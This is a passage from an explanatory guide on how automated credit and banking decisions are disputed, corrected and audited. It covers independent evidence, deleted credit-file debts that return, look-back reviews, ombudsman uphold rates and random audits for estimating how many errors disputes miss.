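The arithmetic suggests that reviewers should look for evidence that could have come out differently if the first decision was wrong. A reviewer can test each item by asking whether the suspected mistake would also have produced it. If a furnisher attached a debt to the wrong person in its database, a confirmation from that database will repeat the mistake, but the signed contract might name the right person.

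| Dispute | Evidence that may repeat the mistake | More independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cash withdrawal with the right card and PIN | The same log, printed again | Camera footage, or proof that the customer was elsewhere |
| Salary payment that a filter flagged | A second run of the filter | Confirmation from the employer, using contact details that the bank found itself |
| Debt in a credit file | The furnisher's coded reply | The signed contract, a settlement agreement or a bankruptcy court record |
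| Fraud marker | The same marker in another database | The payment records and messages on which the firm based it |
| Shortfall in a branch's accounts | Another report from the same software | A cash count, bank statements and suppliers' invoices |

Several records may agree only because they share a source. A reviewer who sees the same debt on three credit reports may feel sure that it is real, but one furnisher may have sent the same error to all three bureaus. She needs to trace each record to its source before counting it as separate evidence.

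Independent evidence can be weak or fail to settle the disputed point. Camera footage may show the customer's son at the cash machine without showing whether she gave him the card. Proof that a customer was elsewhere when her card was used doesn't rule out that she lent it to a friend. A signed loan contract may have been signed by an identity thief, so the reviewer has to compare the signature, the address and the account that received the money with the customer's own.

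The customer's story is evidence too, especially when it includes details that somebody can check. A reviewer can do little with "I was at work", but if the customer says "I was on shift at the hospital until eight, and my manager signed the timesheet", the reviewer can call the manager. Concentrating on such details reduces the need to judge whether the customer sounds honest, which leaves less room for prejudice. Reviewers should also ask quiet or muddled customers for these details, since they are less likely to volunteer them than a fluent liar is.

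Such checks are usually worth the money, but the firm may disagree. Suppose each of the 271 disputes takes £15 of an employee's time to check, and a wrongful freeze costs an innocent customer £300, as in the earlier example. The checks would cost the bank about £4,100. Without them, 235 innocent customers might lose about £70,500 in total. Since the bank pays for checks that mostly benefit customers, it has a reason to keep trusting the filter if it counts only its own costs. Fines and compensation can shift some of the customers' losses onto the bank.

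Sometimes no independent evidence exists, but somebody still has to bear the loss. American law settles some of these cases in the customer's favour. A credit bureau must delete a disputed entry that it can't verify, and a bank can't reject a claim about a disputed transfer unless it has a reasonable basis for believing the transfer was not an error. In other cases, the firm should at least consider why the evidence is missing. If it keeps camera footage for 30 days and took 40 days to open the case, it should not hold the missing footage against the customer.

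## Correcting the case, finding others like it, and outside review

Suppose Northway Mobile confirms that Joan Petrie doesn't owe the £412 debt in her credit file, and her lender approves the loan. The lender may consider the dispute closed. But Northway's records still list Joan as a debtor, Ridgeway Credit Bureau still shows the debt to anyone who buys her report, and a landlord who read that report last week has let the flat to another tenant.

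### What a full correction takes

| Step | What it means for Joan | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the decision | The lender offers the loan on the terms available when it refused her | She has to apply again, perhaps at a higher rate |
| Repair the data at its source | Northway moves the debt to the right person's account | Northway reports the debt again |
| Tell everyone who received the error | Other bureaus, the landlord and other lenders learn that the debt isn't hers | They go on treating her as a debtor |
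| Stop the error from returning | Ridgeway keeps a record of the deletion and compares new data with it | The debt comes back under another name |
| Pay for the losses | Whoever caused the harm covers her extra interest and other costs | Joan pays for a stranger's debt indirectly |

A firm can reverse a decision without fixing its cause. In a Financial Ombudsman Service case study, a bank closed a customer's account instead of her twin sister's. Reopening the account would undo the closure, but the bank could close the wrong account again if the twins were still mixed up in its records.

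European and British data protection law requires a firm that corrects or deletes personal data to inform everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In the United States, a furnisher that finds its data were wrong must tell the other national bureaus it supplied, but a bureau has to notify people who bought an old report only if the customer asks and names them. This duty covers only reports from the past six months, or two years for reports sent to employers. A bureau can help the customer name the recipients by sending a list of recent ones with the result of the dispute.

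Joan may also struggle to find someone who will pay for her losses. The lender relied on a report it had no reason to doubt, Ridgeway published what Northway sent, and Northway is a phone company, so she might need to take a complaint about it to a different ombudsman. The lender's responsibility grows once she tells it about the mistake. It could at least compensate her for any delay it caused after that, and give her a letter confirming the error that she can use in a claim against Ridgeway and Northway.

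### How a deleted debt comes back

On the first of each month, Northway sends Ridgeway a file of all its customers' accounts. On 20 November, a Northway employee tells Ridgeway that the £412 debt isn't Joan's, and Ridgeway deletes it. But the employee doesn't change Northway's billing database, where the debt is still under Joan's name and address, so the next file, on 1 December, lists it again. Because the debt is missing from Joan's credit file, Ridgeway's software adds it, and her score falls back to 445.

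The CFPB found similar faults at Equifax, which accepted an order in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. Equifax sometimes let furnishers upload files that overwrote entries it might already have corrected. It normally hid deleted entries instead of erasing them, so that its software could recognise them if a furnisher sent them again. But it sometimes erased an entry completely, which left the software with no record to compare against new submissions.

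Even when Equifax kept the hidden record, it generally blocked a new entry only if certain details matched exactly or differed trivially. Suppose Northway sells Joan's supposed debt to a collection company in February. The collector reports it under its own name, with a new account number and a £25 fee, so the entry is now for £437. A bureau with Equifax's rule could let it back into her file. Compliance Alliance reports that the CFPB's lawsuit against Experian includes a similar allegation about deleted debts that return under a new furnisher's name. Experian denies wrongdoing.

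A looser matching rule would catch the sold debt, but it might also block a real debt that Joan ran up later with the same collector. The bureau can instead treat a probable match as a reason to ask questions before it publishes the entry. Under American law, a bureau may put a deleted item back only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the customer within five business days of doing so. The certification is weak protection if the collector only checks the debt against the record it bought from Northway. The notice is probably more useful, because Joan will see at once that the debt is someone else's.

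Without that notice, she might discover the debt when she is next refused credit and dispute it again. Equifax presumed a dispute to be frivolous if the customer had already sent two about the same item within 90 days, unless she supplied new information. A customer whose corrected entry has come back usually has none, because the facts haven't changed. Equifax didn't tell the furnisher that she had won an earlier dispute, and Equifax had no code for a returned entry. The order now requires Equifax to read the records of her earlier disputes before dismissing a new one.

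The FTC's study of credit reports suggests that such returns were rare, since deleted items reappeared for only two of the 202 people it followed up. Even so, they can add up at a large bureau such as Equifax, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month. If a third of those disputes ended in a deletion and 1% of the deleted entries returned, about 2,550 entries would reappear each month.

Customers also need to see what the bureau changed. In some letters, Equifax told customers both that it had verified the disputed entry as accurate and that it had deleted the entry. Between February 2022 and May 2023, it told about 250,000 people that investigations were still under way when they had ended. Equifax must now show customers the disputed account as it appeared before and after the investigation, so they can check the correction.

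### Searching for other customers with the same problem

A look-back can start from a single dispute. Suppose Joan's lender receives a dispute from a man who settled a debt two years ago. The reviewer finds that, since a software update on 1 May, the system has treated settled debts as still in collection and deducted at least 60 points for each.

The lender first turns the fault into a query, a precise search that a computer can run over past decisions. For example, the query could find every application since 1 May in which the credit report marked a debt as settled and the system deducted points for it. A description such as "settled debts treated unfairly" is too vague to search for. The search should include applicants the lender accepted, because some may have paid a higher interest rate. The lender also needs the data as they stood on the day of each decision. If it kept only the final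 scores, it can't tell which ones were wrong.

Say the query finds 2,400 applications. The lender recalculates each score without the deduction. It had approved 1,300 of the applicants anyway. Of the 1,100 it refused, 400 would still have scored below 530, and 700 should have got a loan.

An employee then reads a random sample of those 700 cases. If 90 of 100 are genuine and the other ten involve debts that nobody had settled, the query is about 90% accurate. The lender should also sample the refusals the query did not pick out. If there are 9,000 of these and the employee finds the same fault in four of the 200 she reads, the query has missed about 180 people, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 450. If all four reports used the word "satisfied" instead of "settled", the lender can add that word and run the query again.

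The lender then needs a rule for redress, so that people with similar losses get similar treatment. It could offer each of the 700 people the loan they applied for, if they can still afford it, plus £100 for the trouble. Anyone who can show a larger loss should get more. For example, somebody who owed £3,000 to another lender for a year at 24% interest instead of 14% would have paid £300 extra. Sending £100 to all 700 would give about £7,000 to 70 people who weren't entitled to it, but checking every case by hand at £15 each would cost £10,500, so accepting the overpayments is cheaper.

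The lender must then reach people who don't know anything went wrong. If it asks them to apply for compensation, some will think the letter is a scam or throw it away. It can avoid this by paying the £100 into an account it has already verified and explaining the payment in a letter. It should also work out whether any of the 1,300 people it accepted paid too much interest. A month after fixing the software, it can run the query on new decisions to check that the fault has gone.

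Equifax did part of this after a mistake in 2022. From 17 March to 8 April, test code on a live server made some of its scoring models measure time from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax compared the scores and found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least ten points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Lenders may have offered thousands of people worse terms as a result.

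The CFPB's order did not require Equifax to compensate them. The $15 million penalty, which also covered the failures in handling disputes, went into a CFPB fund. New York settled separately for $725,000 over the scoring fault, which had lowered the scores of more than 75,000 of its residents, according to Goodwin. Even if every dollar had gone to those residents, they would have received less than $10 each.

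In March 2022 Equifax also introduced a fault that duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. It repaired the code on 12 April, which stopped new duplicates, but didn't finish removing the existing ones until at least November. While removing them, it found another 10,000 duplicates, some dating back to at least January 2020.

American Honda Finance, a car lender, agreed to more direct redress in another CFPB order from January 2025. During the pandemic, it let customers postpone payments and promised to report their accounts as up to date, but reported them as late. The errors would be easy to find by searching for every account with both an agreed postponement and a late-payment marker for the same month. Honda agreed to pay $10.3 million to customers and a $2.5 million penalty. By contrast, for more than a year Bank of America corrected its reversals of paid claims only for Californians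 who asked it to reconsider.

### The British duty to look for root causes

The FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require British financial firms to take reasonable steps to find and remedy recurring or systemic problems. A firm can do this by analysing what caused individual complaints, considering whether the same causes affect other products, and correcting them where reasonable. A bank that finds a faulty rule in its credit card software should therefore check whether its loan software uses the same rule.

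Guidance that accompanies the rule covers customers who never complained. If a firm discovers a recurring problem, it should work out how many people the problem may have harmed and how badly, and consider whether fairness requires it to contact them. This comes close to requiring a look-back review, but the firm judges what is proportionate.

Many firms stop too early when they investigate the causes of complaints. For *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024), the FCA reviewed 40 firms, each with at least 90 complaints to the ombudsman over three years. Some seemed to treat finishing the analysis as the goal, whether or not they acted on it. Many that made changes did not say whether they had checked the results. One firm traced a rise in complaints to human error and offered its staff support, but did not consider improving its controls or compensating customers. The FCA relied heavily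 on documents, so it may have missed action that firms took but did not record.

The review also recommends a technique called the Five Whys, in which a firm asks why a problem occurred and then asks why again about each answer. In its example, a lender refused a loan because the applicant's credit score was too low. The applicant had expected a loan because of the lender's advertising, which had never been tested with customers. The lender never asks whether the score was right. A lender that copied the example would improve its advertising but might leave a faulty model in use. For an automated decision, the lender also has to ask which data and rule produced the score, and who else they affected.

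A small firm may receive too few complaints to see any pattern. The FCA suggests listening to a sample of customer calls or asking front-line staff where customers get confused. It also praises a firm that studied complaints the ombudsman had rejected, because a customer can have a real problem even when the firm treated her fairly.

### What outside reviewers can order

When a firm won't correct its own mistake, the customer can take the dispute elsewhere. Remedies and access to the software vary widely.

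| Route | What it can lead to | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| UK ombudsman | Compensation or a correction for the customer who complained | The ombudsman can demand evidence about her case and receive some of it in confidence |
| CFPB complaint portal | A reply from the company, but no ruling | None |
| Investigation by a regulator | Fines, changes to the system and sometimes redress for many customers | Investigators can demand records and test results |
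| Court | Damages, and in some cases an order to correct the record | A judge can order disclosure, usually after one side asks for it |

An ombudsman sees more than the customer does, but the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) explains that Parliament set up the service to resolve individual complaints. If an ombudsman compensates one customer for a badly set filter, the bank can leave the filter running for everyone else. In its guidance, the FCA tells firms to look for patterns in ombudsman decisions, which should make it harder to leave such a filter in place, but firms still do this analysis themselves.

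The CFPB's portal relies on publicity. The agency forwards the complaint, the company has up to 60 days to give a final response, and the public can see how the company classified the outcome. A regulator's investigators can uncover much more than a complaint can. For example, an Equifax customer whose score was 12 points too low for three weeks had no way of knowing that the bureau was running test code.

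Courts can compel a firm to answer, but few people will sue over a £40 payment. ProPublica (2026) reported in a follow-up that TransUnion settled Rebecca Sheppard's lawsuit over her ex-husband's student loan soon after a news article described her case. Equifax and Experian denied her allegations, and the case against them continued. The timing doesn't show whether the lawsuit or the article persuaded TransUnion to settle.

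### How often the British ombudsman sides with customers

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) publishes an uphold rate, the share of resolved complaints that it decides in the customer's favour. Its quarterly table sorts complaints by product, so has no separate rate for disputed fraud or account closures. Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests* gives a fraud figure for one bank, and Today in the Markets has an older figure for closures.

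| Type of complaint | Period | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams, Monzo only | 2025 | 34% |
| Account closures | Year to April 2024 | 36% |
| Credit records | April to June 2026 | 36% |
| Current accounts | April to June 2026 | 27% |
| Credit cards | April to June 2026 | 27% |
| Personal loans | April to June 2026 | 22% |
| All products | April to June 2026 | 26% |

Monzo's rate came from 3,372 cases and was the highest among major British banks with many such complaints, so the usual rate is lower. Most fraud complaints also concern payments that people authorised themselves, rather than stolen cards. These made up about 20,000 of the 31,300 fraud and scam complaints that the ombudsman received in 2025, according to MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*. These disputes are usually about whether the bank should have stopped the payment or should refund it, rather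 than who made it.

These rates don't measure how often automated decisions are wrong. Firms settle many complaints before the ombudsman sees them. Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* reports that British firms upheld 55.5% of complaints themselves in the second half of 2025 and paid an average of £215 in redress. At that rate, a bank that receives 1,000 complaints rejects 445. If 50 of those customers go to the ombudsman and it upholds 27% of their complaints, about 14 of them win. Nobody outside the bank examines the other 395 rejections, and those customers may have had weaker or stronger cases than the 50.

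A bank can lower its uphold rate by settling strong complaints early or by making weak decisions that customers are too tired to challenge. The ombudsman may uphold a complaint because the bank took too long, even if the bank had good reason to freeze the account.

The mix of cases also affects the uphold rate. Without complaints about motor finance commission, the rate for April to June would have been 30% instead of 26%. In 2024/25, the ombudsman upheld about 37% of complaints that customers brought themselves but only 27% of those from professional representatives, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Professional representatives brought 3% of cases in the most recent quarter, so a change in the uphold rate may have more to do with who complained than with how banks behaved.

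### India's new ombudsman scheme

India's central bank runs an ombudsman scheme on a much larger scale. Complaints rose from 881,168 in the financial year 2022–23 to 1.34 million in 2024–25, according to Mint (2026). Over the same period, cases disposed of by its central processing centre rose from 468,220 to 776,336. The centre receives and screens complaints, so disposing of one doesn't necessarily mean ruling on it.

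A revised scheme took effect on 1 July 2026. It is free and covers banks, some other lenders, payment firms and credit bureaus, so a customer can use it for a blocked payment or a false entry in her credit file. The ombudsman can award up to 3 million rupees for losses resulting from a firm's failure, and another 300,000 for distress, harassment and expenses, according to Canara Bank's *Salient Features of The Reserve Bank Integrated Ombudsman Scheme, 2026*. There is no upper limit on the amount in dispute.

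The Siasat Daily's *RBI issues revised Integrated Ombudsman Scheme 2026* (2026) reports that, to keep the process quick and cheap, the scheme uses summary proceedings without formal rules of evidence. A customer can therefore submit a screenshot without worrying whether a court would admit it. But the bank can also submit a bare transaction log, and an ombudsman with a heavy caseload may not have time to ask how the software produced it.

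### Does outside pressure make firms correct more errors?

American credit bureaus offer a rough test of outside review. When a bureau answers a complaint sent through the CFPB's portal, it can record that it gave relief, such as changing an entry, or only an explanation. According to ProPublica, the share of complaints that ended in relief rose under the Biden administration to about ten times its 2020 level. The CFPB had published a critical report in 2022 and told the bureaus how to improve their investigations.

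In February 2025, the CFPB's new leadership ordered the agency to stop nearly all its work. Experian's relief rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025, while Equifax's did not fall similarly. TransUnion's held steady until the summer and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's order requires it to assess furnishers' answers before accepting them and to track which furnishers give illogical replies or attract repeated disputes.

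The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate, especially those from credit-repair companies. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints that lack enough documentation to an internal channel. A large increase in illegitimate complaints would lower the relief rate even if a bureau still corrected every real error. Goodwin reports that monthly complaints about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025.

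That could explain TransUnion's fall, because its rate would halve if complaints doubled and none of the additional ones were valid. It can't easily explain Experian's, since even the full sevenfold increase over nearly three years would have cut a 20% rate only to about 3%. Equifax also faced the surge, but the relief it gave mostly grew in proportion to the number of complaints.

The comparison still can't prove that the order protected Equifax's customers. It involves only three companies, which may receive different complaints or define relief differently. The order doesn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB, and Equifax had about a year to make many of the required changes, so those changes can't fully explain its steady rate during 2025. Experian was also under pressure from the CFPB's continuing lawsuit over its handling of disputes, but its rate fell the most. A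 binding order with continuing supervision may influence a company more than a lawsuit that could take years, but one example of each is weak evidence for that.

A high relief rate also doesn't mean that a bureau gets the right answer. A bureau that deleted every disputed entry would have a 100% relief rate but leave lenders with incomplete records. Equifax, like the other two bureaus, told Sheppard that her ex-husband's loan was hers.

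A fairer test would compare how the three bureaus treated the same entry. When one Texan complained about a fraudulent account, Equifax granted relief but TransUnion and Experian did not. If researchers collected several thousand such cases and had independent reviewers check the entries, differences in who complained would matter much less. The researchers would also have to follow the complaints that TransUnion moved to its internal channel, because the public data don't show how those ended. Four senators asked the bureaus to provide data on disputes, complaints and staffing by 14 May 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers* (2026).

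## What dispute records show about a model's errors, and what they miss

Outsiders who study a credit bureau often learn only whether it gave a customer relief. The bureau or lender can record far more about each dispute, and it needs those details to find where its system goes wrong. But even complete dispute records leave out everyone who never complained.

### What to record

The table shows what Joan Petrie's lender could record about her dispute over the £412 debt, and what it would lose by leaving out each field.

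| Field | Joan's record | What the lender can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Loan model 4.2 | Tell whether a later update has already fixed the fault |
| Inputs as they stood | Income of £2,100, 70% of card limit used, one debt in collection | Repeat the calculation that led to the refusal |
| Score | 445 | See whether errors cluster near the cut-off or far below it |
| Cut-off | 530 | Tell whether removing the debt would have changed the decision |
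| Reasons given | Debt in collection, card use, income | Check whether its notices help customers find mistakes |
| Customer's claim | She has never been a Northway customer | Check that the reviewer answered her objection |
| New evidence | Northway's confirmation that the debt isn't hers | Distinguish facts the system lacked from facts it misjudged |
| Reviewer's finding | Debt not hers, corrected score 535, loan approved | Distinguish a proven error from a favour |
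| Kind of error | Another person's record | Count similar cases and send them to the team that can fix them |
| Later outcome | Her repayments, and whether the debt returns to her file | Check whether the reviewer was right |

The lender has to save the first four fields when it makes each decision, because it doesn't yet know who will dispute theirs. If it waits for Joan's complaint and then orders a new credit report, Ridgeway may already have deleted the debt. The lender would then see an applicant with a score of 535 and no apparent reason for its system's refusal.

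In *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, Sandler (2021) studied a sample of about five million American credit files for the CFPB. Furnishers have to mark an account that a customer disputes, but the code they use gives almost no information about the objection. About 40% of the student loans marked this way disappeared from borrowers' files within four years. Some of those loans may have belonged to other people. But undisputed student loans often disappear too, for instance when a borrower combines several into one, so the files don't show how many of the deletions were corrections. The sample also consisted of quarterly snapshots, so it missed disputes that began and ended between them, such as one opened in April and settled in May.

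### Three results that look alike

Suppose a lender changes its decision in 200 of 1,000 disputes and records each as "overturned". In 40 of these cases, the system made the wrong decision from correct data, for example because it treated settled debts as unpaid. In another 90, the decision was right given the data, but the data were wrong, as in Joan's case. In the remaining 70, the lender found no error and approved the loan as a goodwill gesture, perhaps because the customer had been with it for 20 years.

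The overturn rate is 20%, but the lender found an error of some kind in only 13% of disputes and a fault in its own model or rules in only 4%.

The model treated Joan's supposed debt as it should treat a real one. An analyst who sees only the word "overturned" may wrongly conclude that the model is too harsh on people with debts in collection. Making it more lenient would lead to bad loans without stopping the next false entry. The 70 goodwill gestures require no repair, because they aren't evidence that the lender misjudged those applicants.

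A lender can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real error. Alan Moss's reviewer found that one of his two debts belonged to somebody else, but his score was still too low and the refusal stood. If the lender records his case only as "upheld", it loses the evidence of a data error. Lenders should therefore record the reviewer's findings and the outcome of the decision in separate fields.

Some results fit none of the three categories. When a bureau deletes an entry it can't verify, that doesn't prove the entry was false. An applicant who has paid off her credit card since the refusal may get the loan on review, although the original decision was right at the time. The lender should have a category for each of these, or reviewers will put them wherever they seem to fit best.

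### Who disputes

A wrong decision enters the records only if the customer notices it, understands that she can object and persists until the firm opens a case. In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 24% of British customers who had experienced a problem with a credit product or an everyday account in the past year complained about it, compared with 13% for mortgages. These figures cover only problems that people had noticed, many of which concerned poor service or IT failures. People who tried to complain found it difficult or impossible in 57% of cases.

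Firms also fail to act on some complaints that customers make. Research by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC (2018), found that about 408,000 people had told a firm they were dissatisfied, but the firm did not act on it as a complaint. ASIC also found that 17% of adults had considered complaining to a financial firm in the previous year and 8% had done so. Of those who complained, 18% gave up or withdrew, Mortgage Business reports.

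People who dispute are not a random sample of those with wrong decisions, so a lender can't estimate its total errors by scaling up the errors found through disputes. Sandler found dispute marks on 2.8% of car loans in mostly Black American neighbourhoods and 0.8% in mostly white ones. Differences in age, credit score and neighbourhood income explained only part of the gap. Black borrowers may have more errors in their files, or they may find more of them. Refused applicants, for example, receive a notice that may prompt them to check their credit reports.

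To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know who was harmed, including those who did not complain. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) identifies the victims in nine American fraud cases, using company customer databases that investigators had obtained. Raval compared the victims' postcodes with those of people who had complained to government agencies or consumer bodies. The number of complaints per 1,000 victims ranged from 0.35 to 144 across the cases.

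One company, Platinum, defrauded people who applied for payday loans. In mostly Black areas, the share of residents it defrauded was 2.85 times the national average, but the share who complained was only 1.42 times the average. Anyone who counted complaints would have noticed the problem but underestimated it by half. Across all nine cases, complaints per victim fell by 61% as the Black share of an area's population rose from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the Hispanic share.

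Raval's figures describe areas rather than individuals, and complaints to outside bodies rather than disputes with a bank, so a lender can't apply them directly to its own customers. They show that a group can complain more than others and still be under-represented relative to its number of victims. Another paper by Raval found much higher rates of finance-related complaints from Black communities, but it did not adjust for the number of victims.

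An easier complaint form won't necessarily make the records more representative. *Hassle Costs and Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2023) found that complaints rose by 40% when the FTC redesigned its complaint website. The increase was largest among older and white consumers, and the additional complaints were less likely to report a financial loss. A lender's overturn rate may therefore change after it improves its form, even if its model hasn't changed.

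Persistence may also affect who wins. In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, Haendler and Heimer (2025) analysed nearly two million complaints to the CFPB, in which successful customers received an average of $1,470. They found little evidence that differences between firms determined who got money back. The complexity of the product and the customer's engagement mattered more, so a payout is a poor measure of how badly a firm erred.

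### How to run a random audit

Raval could correct for victims who didn't complain by giving complaints from mostly Black areas about twice the weight of those from a typical area. He could calculate that weight only because he had lists of victims. A lender has no such list, but it can estimate how many customers it has wronged by auditing a random sample of its decisions, disputed or not. The FTC's study of credit reports used a random sample for the same reason.

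For refused loans, the lender starts with the system's log of every refusal over a period such as the past three months. It removes the cases that customers disputed, because reviewers have already examined them, and picks 500 of the rest at random. Nobody may replace a difficult case with an easier one.

The auditor has to do the work of a dispute reviewer without an objection to guide her. She can phone the applicant, read out the facts that counted most and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. She should also check damaging entries with the furnisher. If she only rereads the file, she will take Joan's false debt as real and agree with the refusal.

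Some applicants won't answer, and they may resemble the people who never dispute. Suppose 400 of the 500 respond and the auditor finds 20 wrong refusals among them, or 5%. If the error rate among the other 100 is twice as high, the rate for the whole sample is 6%. The lender should try other ways to reach those who don't answer, check what it can without their help, and report how much the estimate would change with different error rates among them.

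A bank can't wait until the end of the quarter to audit frozen accounts. It could give every new freeze a one-in-twenty chance of a full review within two days by someone outside the fraud team, who would release the money if the customer was innocent and the law allowed it. The reviewer must also avoid revealing any report of suspected crime. Some cases will still be unclear after two days, because victims may not report a scam for weeks. The bank should record these as unresolved and look at them again after three months. If it counts them as fraud, it will underestimate its false positives.

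An audit of refused loans can show that the lender used incorrect data or misapplied a rule, but not whether an applicant refused on accurate data would have repaid, because that applicant never got the loan.

The ICO's draft guidance says that spot checks don't satisfy a customer's right to human intervention, because the customer must be able to start the review. A British lender therefore needs both the audit and a dispute procedure.

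### Two groups of refused applicants

Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications, half from homeowners and half from tenants. Each group files 1,000 disputes. The lender then audits 500 undisputed refusals from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Disputes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decisions overturned | 400 | 100 |
| Overturn rate | 40% | 10% |
| Undisputed refusals | 49,000 | 49,000 |
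| Errors in the audit of 500 | 12 (2.4%) | 28 (5.6%) |
| Estimated errors among undisputed refusals | 1,176 | 2,744 |
| Estimated errors in total | 1,576 | 2,844 |
| Share of errors that disputes caught | 25% | 3.5% |

The audit suggests that group B has nearly twice as many errors as group A, but from the disputes alone, the lender would conclude that its system treats group A worse. Disputes caught only 500 of an estimated 4,420 errors across both groups, or about 11%.

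The audit samples are small, so these totals are uncertain. By the usual formula, the margin of error is about 660 for group A and 990 for group B. Group A's total therefore plausibly lies between 920 and 2,230, and group B's between 1,860 and 3,830. These ranges overlap, but the margin for the difference between the groups is smaller than the two margins added together:

√(657² + 988²) ≈ 1,187

The estimated difference is 1,268 errors, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 80 to 2,450. Group B probably has more errors, but perhaps only slightly more. Disputes may have caught between 9% and 15% of the errors.

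Auditing 2,000 cases per group would halve these margins. At half an hour per case, that would take one reviewer about 333 working days, compared with 83 for the smaller audit.

The formula accounts only for sampling error. The estimates also assume that the reviewers and auditors were always right, an assumption that matters more because errors are rare. If auditors mistook 2% of sound refusals for errors, about ten of the 12 errors in group A's sample would be false alarms. The estimated totals would fall to about 600 and 1,900. Group B would still be worse off, but disputes would have caught 20% of all errors instead of 11%.

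The gap could come from auditors catching errors more reliably in one group than in the other. If they missed half the errors in group A and none in group B, the true totals would be 2,752 and 2,844. The lender can test for this by planting known errors from both groups among the audited cases.

The totals also treat every overturned decision as an error and every upheld one as correct. If 100 of group A's reversals were goodwill gestures, its total would drop to 1,476. If one in five of the upheld decisions was wrong, the totals in the table would rise by 120 for group A and 180 for group B. To check for such mistakes, the lender can include some upheld decisions in the audit without telling the auditors that a colleague has already reviewed them.

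These figures don't show why group B won so few disputes. Its members may have disputed more correct decisions, had trouble getting documents, or faced more sceptical reviewers. Or they may have suffered from a badly set rule, which customers can't easily see or prove. The lender would have to read the cases to find out.

### Whether disputes alone could give the right answer

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find groups that are harmed at higher rates, using only the reports people submit. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system has dealt with. It requires an assumption about the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If a group's share of the reports is β times its share of the people, and its report-to-incidence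 ratio is at most b times the average, then its rate of harm is at least β ÷ b times the average.

In the researchers' example, a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, so its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person. In tests on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, and needed only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

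For the two groups of refused applicants, the method's result depends heavily on b. If the lender counts every dispute as a report, the groups look identical. If it counts only overturned decisions, group A accounts for 80% of the reports and 50% of the refusals, so β is 1.6. Assuming again that b is 1.25, the lender would conclude that group A's error rate is at least 1.28 times the average. But disputes caught 25% of group A's errors and 11% of errors overall, so the true b is about 2.24. Dividing 1.6 by 2.24 gives 0.71, which matches the ratio of group A's estimated error rate to the average. The method is sound, but the lender can't know b without an audit or something like Raval's lists of victims.

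Disputes still turn up errors with less reviewing than an audit does. This lender found an error in one of every four disputed cases it reviewed, compared with one in 25 audited cases. Customers can also report faults that nobody at the lender has thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports help people discover harms, but that the reports have to be combined before anyone can act on them. A lender could use disputes to learn what kinds of error exist and the audit to estimate how common they are.

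### How to read an overturn rate

The ICO's draft guidance tells firms to monitor the results of human reviews, and says the system may need fixing if reviewers regularly change the decisions people challenge. However, a low overturn rate doesn't prove that the system works.

The rate depends on the reviewers as well as the system:

overturn rate = (share of disputed decisions that were wrong × share of those that reviewers reverse) + (share that were right × share of those that reviewers reverse)

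Two banks can have the same overturn rate but leave very different numbers of customers with wrong decisions. Suppose reviewers at both banks never reverse a right decision. At the first, 5% of disputed decisions were wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those. At the second, 60% were wrong and reviewers correct 5% of those. Both overturn 3% of disputed decisions, but out of 1,000 disputes, the first leaves 20 customers with a wrong decision and the second leaves 570. Experian's relief rate of under 1% in 2025 could likewise come from baseless complaints or from poor reviews.

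Clear notices can also raise a lender's overturn rate without any change in the model's errors. If customers can see whether a refusal was justified, those with no case will not pursue a dispute, and a larger share of the remaining disputes will succeed. There is no normal overturn rate for comparison. British firms uphold a little over half of the complaints they receive, but that figure covers complaints of every kind, not only disputes about automated decisions.

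The audit helps to tell these situations apart.

| Overturn rate | Errors in the audit | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Many | The system is often wrong | Which kinds of error are most common |
| High | Few | Customers dispute the right cases, or reviewers are generous | How many reversals were goodwill gestures |
| Low | Many | Reviewers miss errors, or the people affected don't dispute | Upheld disputes, and how many planted errors reviewers catch |
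| Low | Few | The system works well, or the auditors have the same blind spots as the reviewers | Whether auditors contact customers and furnishers |

The number of disputes also needs careful interpretation. A commentator quoted in MoneyWeek's *The number of investment and pension complaints has dropped* suggests that complaints may fall because firms are misreporting them or settling problems early, or because customers have given up on complaining.

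Managers can also distort the overturn rate once they are judged by it. A manager told to lower it can fix the system, but it is quicker to press reviewers to uphold more decisions. That pressure won't help her if her target is instead the audit's estimate of total errors, which includes errors in decisions that reviewers upheld.

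## Repairing and retraining the model from disputes

Once a lender knows what kinds of error it makes, it can choose a repair. Retraining, which means fitting the model again to an updated set of past cases, is the wrong repair for most disputes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that the source of a wrong decision sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic.

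| What the lender finds | Suitable repair | What retraining might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Northway Mobile reports a debt that Joan Petrie doesn't owe | Northway corrects its billing database | Make the model too lenient towards people with real debts |
| A bureau has put two people's records in one file | The bureau tightens its matching rule | Nothing useful, because the model can't see whose records they are |
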